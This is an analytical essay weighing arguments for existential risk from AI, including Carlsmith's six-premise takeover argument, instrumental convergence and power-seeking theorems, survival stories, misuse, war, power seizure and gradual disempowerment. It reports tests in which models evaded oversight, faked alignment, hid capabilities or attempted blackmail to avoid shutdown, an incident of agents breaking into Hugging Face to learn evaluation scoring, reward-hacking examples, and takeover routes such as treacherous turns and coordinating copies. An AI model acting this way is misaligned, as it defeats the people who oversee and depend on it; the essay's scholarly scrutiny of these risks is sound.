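GPT-4 prompted another dispute over whether the founders should change their minds. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, discussed whether MIRI's leading figures should now think alignment is easier, given that the model seemed to follow instructions and moral constraints fairly well. MIRI's defenders answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Earlier writing supports them, since Bostrom had already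 distinguished between an AI working out the intended goals and being built to pursue them. However, Barnett had said he was not accusing MIRI of expecting AIs to misunderstand human values. MIRI's consistency on this point does not settle whether GPT-4's behaviour should have lowered anyone's estimate of how hard alignment is.

### How much a change of argument counts

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a sense of how much Ngo's warning is worth. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an outsider gives even odds that a field's central conclusion is right. Suppose also that, over fifteen years, a field's lead argument changes with probability 0.6 if the conclusion is right, since good fields also replace crude early arguments, and with probability 0.8 if it is wrong. On learning that the argument changed, the outsider should calculate:

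(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43 per cent

The drop is only seven points because a field is nearly as likely to change its lead argument when its conclusion is correct as when it is wrong. If fields with correct conclusions did so only 20 per cent of the time, the probability that the conclusion is correct would fall to 20 per cent. How seriously to take the warning therefore depends on how often such fields change their lead argument, and no one in this dispute offered a count.

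Ngo and Dai disagreed on roughly this point. Dai accepted that some of the changes were real but thought there were no more of them than he would expect if AI safety were important. Ngo replied that he had found more changes than he had previously thought there were, so his confidence should fall a little. Both can be right, because someone who knew about the changes beforehand has already taken them into account and should not adjust for them again.

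Repeated changes would be stronger evidence. With the invented numbers, two independent changes would lower the probability to 36 per cent, and four would lower it to 24 per cent. But the actual changes probably weren't independent, since the rise of machine learning prompted several of them. The evidence would also be stronger if the same people switched arguments just after losing a debate, cited nothing new, and kept exactly the same confidence. Yudkowsky's 2017 revision doesn't fit that description, and neither do the milder conclusions Adamczewski found in later authors.

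In this calculation, a changed argument lowers the probability to 43 per cent, so an unchanged one must raise it, to 67 per cent. A critic therefore cannot treat both as signs of motivated reasoning without saying more about how the arguments changed or why they stayed the same.

### The record since 2020

For a few years, summaries of the case gave the jump less prominence. Grace (2022) began her outline in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for philosophers by Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, treats power-seeking as a separate argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists supporters of each argument with dates. Those listed for the argument that highly competent AIs with bad goals will end up directing the future range from Bostrom in 2014 to Yudkowsky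 in 2024, so at least one central argument kept its supporters throughout.

The argument from rapid self-improvement then returned with new support. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) starts from the trend in algorithmic efficiency, which it estimates has improved roughly threefold per year. If AI systems took over AI research, they might fit ten years of that progress into one, a gain of about 100,000 times. This is still an argument for an intelligence explosion, but it rests on a measured trend and a guess about how much automation would speed it up, so new data can count against it more easily than against the 1998 version.

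In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for opponents to answer, and said that this book came closest to one. They were defending their own work, which critics had told them would destroy the world. One commenter compared the essay with Barnett's 2023 writing and accused him of rationalising. Barnett replied that his views had changed, but by less than the commenter inferred. Ngo's test applies to Barnett as much as to the people he criticises, and here too it gives only weak evidence until someone checks which views changed and why.

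In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review, the writer Clara Collier made the opposite complaint to Ngo's, that Yudkowsky's conclusion had stayed the same since the 2000s even though the technology had changed completely. In 2006, she wrote, he assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand and expected the AIs' values to warp during rapid self-improvement. The new book argues that AIs will have alien values because developers grow them through training. Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, suspected that Yudkowsky was accepting only the evidence that suited his thesis. The danger may instead not depend on how people build AI, but then, as she pointed out, the chapter on how they build it adds little support for the conclusion.

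Collier also argued that the book's case needs a sudden jump in AI capability, which the book barely defends. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's takeover story deliberately features an AI that cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. He argued that humanity gets only one attempt, as it would at deflecting an asteroid detected late, because failure is global and irreversible however much people learned beforehand. In the comments on that post, Collier withdrew her claim that everything in the book rested on an intelligence explosion, but maintained that without some radical discontinuity the case may be plausible but cannot be certain. Six years earlier, Adamczewski had reached a similar conclusion about Bostrom's argument.

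*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (FOOM is a nickname for the intelligence explosion) suggests how a break could occur even if abilities rise smoothly. Earlier systems might already be scheming, and the first one able to take over would do so, so the jump would be in the consequences. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, found that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs too powerful to stop. If the last safe system closely resembles the first dangerous one, lessons from it may carry over, unless the earlier system was hiding its goals, as in the treacherous turn.

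In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the time it finishes training. It later takes over the world. Collier doubted that deep technical ability would arrive together with superhuman planning and a drive for power.

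## Testing the argument that misaligned AI will take power

Dividing the takeover argument into steps helps show where doubts like Collier's apply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), states the argument as six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

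1. **Possibility.** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. 65 per cent.
2. **Incentives.** People have strong incentives to build such systems. 80 per cent.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use. 40 per cent.
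4. **Power-seeking.** Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. 65 per cent.
5. **Disempowerment.** This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. 40 per cent.
6. **Catastrophe.** That loss is an existential catastrophe. 95 per cent.

Multiplying the six gives the chance that they are all true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent

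The premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment lower the total probability the most. Carlsmith expected perfect alignment to be very hard, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and developers can limit those. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, unless a system managed to deceive its testers. Damage of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of permanently disempowering everyone.

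Carlsmith treated his numbers as tentative. When he put in low and high estimates, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central figure varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also noted a selection effect on his judgement, because the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for worrying about it.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent, without saying which premises had changed. Small changes could account for the increase, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the product to 12 per cent. In 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to join the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that, as far as he could tell, he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person there.

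### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

In the online discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter objected that a 5 per cent risk means 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found far too confident. The report multiplies the probabilities of several steps, and this may partly explain the low figure. Yudkowsky calls the problem the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100 per cent, so each extra step lowers the product. For example, ten steps at 90 per cent each give a product of about 35 per cent.

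People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the premises about alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each premise taken alone is 50 per cent likely, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is 36.5 per cent, because someone who learns that the first premise is true should become 90 per cent sure that alignment is hard and raise their estimates of the other two.

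Carlsmith discussed both problems in the report. He put the probability of power-seeking as high as 65 per cent partly because, if the earlier premises are true, people are probably already building dangerous systems that someone will be tempted to use. He accepted that disaster could also happen without all six premises being true, for example if somebody built such a system out of curiosity, and would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for that. But he argued that a single overall forecast can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better.

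As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak support for his estimate, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

A better test is to compare someone else's estimates for the same three premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI gave them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. His result differs from Carlsmith's by a factor of 17 even though they split the argument identically, so the number of steps cannot explain most of their disagreement. They differ by a factor of only 1.3 on whether powerful systems will be possible by 2070, 2.7 on whether alignment is much harder than building something misaligned but tempting to use, and almost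 5 on whether misaligned systems, once in use, will disempower humanity.

### What instrumental convergence has to show

The claims that alignment is difficult and that misaligned AI would seek power both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. If this is true, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system with contamination from a nuclear plant, which is hard to clean up but does not try to stop the people cleaning it.

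The philosopher David Thorstad, whose labels for Carlsmith's premises appear in the list above, thinks people use the term for claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

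An agent can have a use for power without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the law. Similarly, very few people want to rule the world. Many published definitions of instrumental convergence, including that of Bales and colleagues, cover only the claim that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad argues that the takeover argument needs the stronger claim that AI systems would do whatever it takes to gain power.

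Defenders often argue for the third claim by citing known failures of training. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any. In other cases, a goal learned in training carries over badly to new settings. An agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when it was moved to a place with plenty of keys. Either kind of failure could be hard to detect, because developers cannot fully interpret their systems and a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

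Thorstad accepts that such failures will happen, but not that they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it threatens nobody. To cause a catastrophe, a system must care far too little about what happens to humanity, or value something else so much that it outweighs humanity. Many of the standard examples of misalignment come from very simple systems. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in a story by Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

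That exchange is weak evidence, because a model's answer about what it would do may not match its behavior. By 2025, Carlsmith had some sympathy for the view that it is easy to write a rule forbidding an AI to take over the world, and that the hard part is building an AI that obeys its rules.

### Counting outcomes

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. Most of the later proofs build on a 2021 paper by Alex Turner, Rohin Shah and three others.

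In a toy example, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it is switched off permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose any of three other outcomes and stay there forever. Each of the four outcomes carries a random reward drawn from the same distribution, and nothing else carries any reward. Each outcome is therefore equally likely to be the best. Since three of the four are on the right, an agent that maximises its reward will avoid being switched off three times in four.

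The result doesn't depend on dice. Any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. The 10 falls on the left in six of them and on the right in 18.

Turner and colleagues generalised this. Suppose the futures available on one side include a relabelled copy of all those available on the other. Then, whatever rewards one starts with, at least as many ways of reassigning them favour the side with more options as favour the side with fewer. They also defined the power of a state *s*:

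Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* itself. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average is taken over all the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each outcome in the toy case has a random reward between 0 and 1, the state on the left has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, while the junction has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three.

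From this, Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that plan far ahead will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad makes three objections.

The proof is about keeping options open, and the conjecture about resources goes well beyond it. The formula defines power only as being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales also has reason to seek it. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

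The result is also suspiciously easy to reverse. Thorstad imagines replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the left path in the toy case led to ten of these states instead of the single switched-off state, ten of the 13 outcomes would be on the left, and the agent would go there 77 per cent of the time. If this would work on a real AI, the danger has an easy solution. It might not work, because a real AI might treat counting sheep for ever as much the same as being switched off, but in that case counting outcomes is a poor guide to what the AI will do.

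Thorstad's last objection is that training does not assign an AI's values at random. He himself would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. One can list any number of other crimes he might commit against her, and most ways of randomly reassigning his values among these options would make him a criminal. But making the list longer doesn't change how he behaves, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system with imperfect training to learn at least that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

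These objections show that the theorem does not prove AI will take over. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because his premise about power-seeking concerns only some of the systems in use, and his premise about disempowerment concerns their combined effect. Neither premise requires a wide range of possible agents to want to rule the world. If companies deploy millions of systems, a badly misaligned minority might be enough to take power, although it would have to overcome both humanity and the other systems.

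Another reply drops the assumption that nobody knows anything about the goals AI systems will have. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that companies want AI workers that will promote the company's success over long periods, often at a rival's expense. Training AI systems to do this may favour conflict. Rory Svarc objected that an AI might want some power without wanting enough to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues agreed with the general point, but answered that AIs may live in hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them, take the product of their labour and frustrate their goals, and that this would make a desire for self-preservation more dangerous. But they needed to show only that instrumental convergence takes a few percentage points off the chance of successful alignment, which is a much weaker claim than Thorstad's third claim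 and easier to defend.

### Garfinkel's objections to the classic arguments

Six years before Thorstad's paper, Garfinkel criticised the counting of possibilities in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He observed that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With ten windows, only one of the 1,024 combinations has them all closed. Nobody expects airlines to fly with open windows, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Garfinkel thought such counts might have some predictive value, but the question is whether the process that produces the technology favours harmless versions strongly enough to outweigh the counts.

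Garfinkel also objected that the classic arguments relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments, and that many assumed a sudden jump in one system's abilities. He questioned the claim that machines would get human preferences wrong because these are too subtle for anyone to state precisely. He suspected machines might learn them from examples, as they had learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, though nobody can state precisely how to do those things either. He found some newer arguments plausible, but many of them consisted of only a few recent blog posts, and he was uncomfortable with people redirecting careers and millions of dollars on that basis.

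One listener replied that the classic arguments were correct but overextended. On this view, instrumental convergence is true, and so is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. The listener thought the mistake was to treat these abstract claims as the whole case, which also needs premises about how developers will build AI and what goals will result. The listener compared this to the early days of a science, when researchers have a vague picture that later work fills in.

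Garfinkel largely agreed. He did not dispute either claim as people usually state it, but thought the two fell far short of establishing a high risk. He added that the claim of a sudden jump, by contrast, might be false.

The distinction matters because a false premise makes every argument that uses it unsound, whereas a missing premise can still be supplied. Until it is, the argument does not support any particular probability. The premise still seems to have been missing in 2026, when Thorstad concluded that the argument needs substantive assumptions about how AI systems are built, how they learn and what they learn from.

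### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years and give four answers, which they call survival stories. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity (a technical plateau), or people could ban the research (a cultural plateau). If powerful AI does arrive, its goals could give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable the systems that aim to (oversight). By destruction they mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. AI control of politics would not count by itself.

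Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The paper considers several imaginary people, each of whom estimates how likely each story is to succeed if the previous ones have failed. For each person, it multiplies the four chances of failure to get the probability that humanity is destroyed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
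| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable, and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Their method is useful because it requires sceptics to say which story they believe and how strongly. But the figures are illustrations, and they depend on the number of steps as much as Carlsmith's do. Adding a fifth way to survive, also with a 50 per cent chance, would cut the moderate optimist's risk to about 3 per cent.

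The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed a fifth way of surviving, in which aligned AI systems hold back misaligned ones. More generally, Dung argued that the method gives an upper bound on the risk, because it leaves out ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound, because catastrophe could also happen in ways his six premises don't cover. Cappelen and colleagues accepted Dung's point in principle but doubted that their estimate was much too high. They compared their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, since friends seldom stay away for a reason that isn't on the list. The comparison is generous to their method, given that people have plenty of experience with parties but none of living alongside superintelligent machines.

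Each story has its own difficulty. A technical plateau would have to last for thousands of years despite the money and talent going into AI, and it would also have to prevent danger from millions of systems no smarter than people. A ban would require countries to agree even though each would gain by breaking the agreement. An accident might lead to a ban, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the airship business, but no known restraint after an accident has lasted close to a thousand years. Alignment requires only that AI be indifferent enough to leave people alone, but if an indifferent AI flew off into space, companies would try again to build one they could use.

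The argument that oversight will eventually fail relies heavily on long periods of time. Human supervisors and off switches sometimes fail, and small risks add up. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity each year, a figure invented for illustration, the risk would be about 5 per cent over fifty years and 95 per cent over three thousand. So someone can accept this argument and still think that oversight will probably work until 2070. The argument also assumes that the risk never falls to almost nothing. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to repeatedly gain abilities that existing safeguards can't handle, but that is a forecast about centuries of technology.

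The dispute with Svarc shows that the takeover argument is weakest in its step from conflict to destruction. Svarc pointed out that countries have conflicting goals and mostly do not wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries deter each other because their strength is comparable, and that people could not deter an AI vastly stronger than they are. They added that over thousands of years countries might well destroy each other too. Both replies rely on an extra assumption to defend the prediction of disempowerment, either a huge gap in power or a very long time.

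Soares argues that the gap in capability could be huge. He thinks a sufficiently capable system could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into every human body and then kill everyone at once, and that it would mainly need high-quality thinking to do this. He also expects abilities to arrive abruptly, because 90 per cent of such a design would not produce 90 per cent of the effect. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and took years to improve. He also found it harder to describe how one system could take over without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking.

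Takeover could also happen without a secret weapon. Carlsmith's report describes misaligned systems that pay or persuade people to work for them, coordinate among many copies of themselves, and gain much of their power peacefully by selling useful services. A treacherous turn could come years after release, and competition between companies could cause failures to continue even as everyone saw them getting worse. Each of these routes could lead to disempowerment, but each also gives people time to notice and respond. Carlsmith expected large failures to bring product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans.

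Disempowerment is therefore the weakest premise, in that it has the least support relative to how much the argument depends on it. Carlsmith and Soares also disagree most about this premise. Carlsmith gives the same 40 per cent probability to the premise that alignment is difficult, but researchers can at least run experiments on that one.

The choice of survival story also affects what work is worth doing. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technique that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Someone who puts most hope in a ban should therefore spend some effort preparing to make use of the next accident, while someone who puts most hope in oversight should work on preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues do not recommend causing accidents or letting every accident happen.

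### What evidence from 2025 and 2026 changes

Two of the argument's premises look much better supported now than in 2021: that it will be possible to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power, and that there will be strong incentives to build it. Carlsmith's main reason for doubting the incentives was that planning and awareness of power might not be useful for many tasks, so companies would get by with narrow tools. By 2026 the leading companies were competing to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long pieces of work. This does not show that AI agents can outdo the best people at strategy or persuasion, but Carlsmith's estimate of a 65 per cent chance that building such AI will be possible by 2070 now seems low.

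The evidence on alignment difficulty is mixed. Language models understand human wishes better than the classic arguments led many people to expect, as the dispute over GPT-4 showed, but evidence has also grown that models can act against wishes they understand. When Svarc complained that their examples were old, Cappelen and colleagues cited tests in which leading models tried to escape oversight, pretended to have accepted new values, hid how capable they were, or attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Researchers had set up these situations to see whether misbehaviour would occur, so the tests show that it can happen but give little idea of how often it does in ordinary use.

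Some of the behaviour also depended on whether the model believed it was being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which rearranges Carlsmith's premises, lists this kind of awareness as a precondition for the danger, since some systems must know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such awareness also weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism, that testing would expose most problems before release.

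The independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Because the agents harmed real systems, the incident is stronger evidence for the power-seeking premise than bad behaviour in an invented scenario. It supports Thorstad's second claim, that agents will pursue access and control when these help with a task. There is still no comparable evidence for the third claim, that agents will pursue them to the point of disempowering humanity, and the damage so far is far below $1 trillion.

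The same incidents could make disempowerment less likely. Carlsmith counted on early warnings of this kind when he gave the power-seeking premise a 35 per cent chance of being false, and such warnings have now begun to appear. They lower the risk only if developers and governments fix the causes, and a fix that merely teaches systems to hide misbehaviour would raise it. Nobody can test by experiment how the world would respond to a much larger failure, so the evidence on the disempowerment premise has changed less than the evidence on any other premise about AI's behaviour.

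Whether an AI takeover would be a catastrophe depends more on ethics than on experiments. Some philosophers think humanity's successors might be wiser than people, or that a future without humans need not be a disaster. Carlsmith allowed that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative. He objected to people losing control before they had understood the choice and made it deliberately.

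## Testing the arguments from misuse, competition and gradual loss of control

The main alternatives to the takeover argument concern misuse for mass harm, war made worse by AI, the seizure of power by a small group, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of the future to nobody in particular. None of these arguments depends on an AI seeking power. But each combines two claims, that AI will do great harm and that the harm will be existential, and people often offer evidence for the first as if it supported the second.

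Forecasts for the two claims differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from mid-2026, the median AI expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was 5 per cent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly and 1 per cent if it progresses slowly. A catastrophe of that size could still leave some seven billion people alive.

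The answer also depends on how "existential risk" is defined. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the term should mainly mean the risk of extinction. Under that definition, neither a permanent world dictatorship nor the disempowerment of people who stay alive and well fed would count. Both can count under the wider definition, which includes losing control of humanity's future, but only if the loss is permanent.

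### Misuse for mass harm

The misuse argument has four premises:

1. AI enables many more people to make something that could kill on a huge scale, such as an engineered pathogen.
2. Some of those people try to use it.
3. They manage the practical steps that AI cannot do for them, and get past society's defences.
4. The damage is existential.

There is good evidence that AI can supply dangerous knowledge. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. The system only produced a list of molecules, though, and turning one into a weapon would take much more work.

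The newest evidence concerns computer security. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The discovery shows that the models could help find flaws that earlier checks had missed, but it does not show that criminals could repeat it, or that anyone would die if they did. The companies reported no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Defenders may still need time, because they cannot patch a mathematical weakness as they would a programming error. The two companies now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several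 years from now.

The best objection to the third premise comes from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that people rarely write down. Governments can intervene at those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and this works whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly defensive because defenders know their own systems best.

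But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can move faster than institutions, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. They describe governments' record of preparing for such attacks as underwhelming. They also think restricting access to the best models would gain a few months at most. If they are right, attackers could have the advantage for a while, which is enough to support the claim of great harm.

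The fourth premise is the weakest. More attackers means more attacks, but not necessarily worse ones. If AI raised the number of people who could make a dangerous pathogen from 1,000 to 100,000, and each had a one in a million chance per year of trying, attempts would go from one every thousand years to one every ten. If defences stopped nine in ten, one attack would succeed per century. That would be terrible, but if only one successful attack in a thousand could end civilisation for good, the existential risk would be 1 in 100,000 per year.

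For misuse to be a large existential risk, AI would have to raise that one in a thousand as well. It might do so by helping someone design a pathogen that is deadlier, more contagious and harder to treat than any in nature. Swoboda and colleagues think AI could make such pathogens possible. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the opposing view, that technology capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that the risk is existential. Nobody can safely test the worst case, and people who know how to cause it have good reason not to publish.

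### War made worse by AI

The argument from war needs fewer new inventions, because nuclear weapons already exist. It has three premises:

1. Rival states race to develop AI and put it into their armed forces.
2. On balance, this makes a major war more likely or more destructive.
3. The war permanently cripples humanity.

The AI race has begun, at least judging by leaders' statements and government purchases. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

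A race can leave everyone worse off even if nobody wants a war. Suppose two nuclear powers are each deciding whether to use AI to respond faster to a warning of attack. Both would be safer if neither did. But each fears being slower than the other, so both do, and officers have less time to catch a false alarm. A government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI might also be tempted to strike first.

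The second premise is the weakest because AI could also ease competition. Better surveillance might reassure a government that no attack is coming, or make an arms treaty easier to verify. *Ten arguments* concedes that it isn't clear how AI will affect most competitive situations.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to cut corners. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a country that runs an unsafe power station suffers most of the consequences itself. This is a good reason to expect caution with AI in hospitals or banks. However, they exclude military AI, which they agree is a concern, and their comparison suggests that countries would race to build it as they did nuclear weapons.

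Even if AI makes war more likely, this may add little to existential risk. If AI raised the chance of a great-power war this century from 20 to 25 per cent, and one in fifty such wars caused an existential catastrophe, it would add 0.1 percentage points to that risk. These figures are guesses, and new weapons could make the one-in-fifty figure much higher. But a five-point rise in the chance of a great-power war would be a very serious harm even if humanity recovered from such a war.

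### Seizure of power by a small group

The argument from power seizure covers the case that Google DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves out, where the developer or a government does the harm. It has four premises:

1. A few people gain control of AI far more capable than anyone else's, or of the AI systems that run a state.
2. These systems do the work for which rulers have always needed officials, police and soldiers, so those people can no longer stop a ruler by refusing to obey.
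3. The group takes power and keeps it permanently.
4. Humanity permanently loses most of what the future could have offered.

Some of the means for AI-assisted surveillance already exist. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that the US government generally needs a warrant to wiretap an American's phone, but can often acquire private data in other ways. AI makes this data more useful because it can read more of it than any staff of analysts could. Two of the world's ten largest economies are now authoritarian. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gives roughly a 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the other eight will become authoritarian by 2040.

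The argument's weakest premise is that a dictatorship built with AI would be permanent. Democratic backsliding does great harm, but countries have recovered from it. *Ten arguments* adds that anything that empowers people could empower the wrong ones, so this risk gives no special reason to fear AI. The best reply is that earlier dictators depended on people, and some fell because their soldiers refused to fire, their officials defected, or other countries defeated them. Replacing those soldiers and officials with AI systems would remove the first two dangers, and a large enough lead in AI would remove the third. Rulers would still die, though, and nobody has shown how a dictatorship would keep their successors from fighting each other or changing course.

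This argument also depends on someone having made AI reliably loyal, whereas the takeover argument depends on alignment being hard. Evidence that alignment is easy should therefore reduce worry about takeover and increase worry about the people who give the AI its orders.

Measures against misuse can make it easier to seize power. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that dangerous abilities will eventually reach models that run on ordinary computers, and that many people find the state's most likely responses almost as appalling as the threat. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly fear that each new model would bring demands for more government control over what people may build and publish. As a possible check, LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the US executive should need Congress's approval before using AI in certain high-risk ways. This would make it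 harder to accumulate power slowly and legally, but would do much less to stop a leader already willing to ignore Congress.

### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues make this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* and in a 2025 conference version, *Position*. Their premises are roughly these:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of the work that keeps economies, states and cultures going.
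2. Institutions have served people's interests only because they needed people's participation.
3. Competition forces decision-makers to replace people with AI, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't.
4. Trouble in one part of society spreads to the others, so people cannot use the state, for example, to repair the economy.
5. People lose their influence permanently, and this is an existential catastrophe.

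Gradual loss of control does not require anyone to be foolish or malicious. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as a build-up of many local decisions to delegate, often rational ones, but treats irreversible loss as an extreme scenario.

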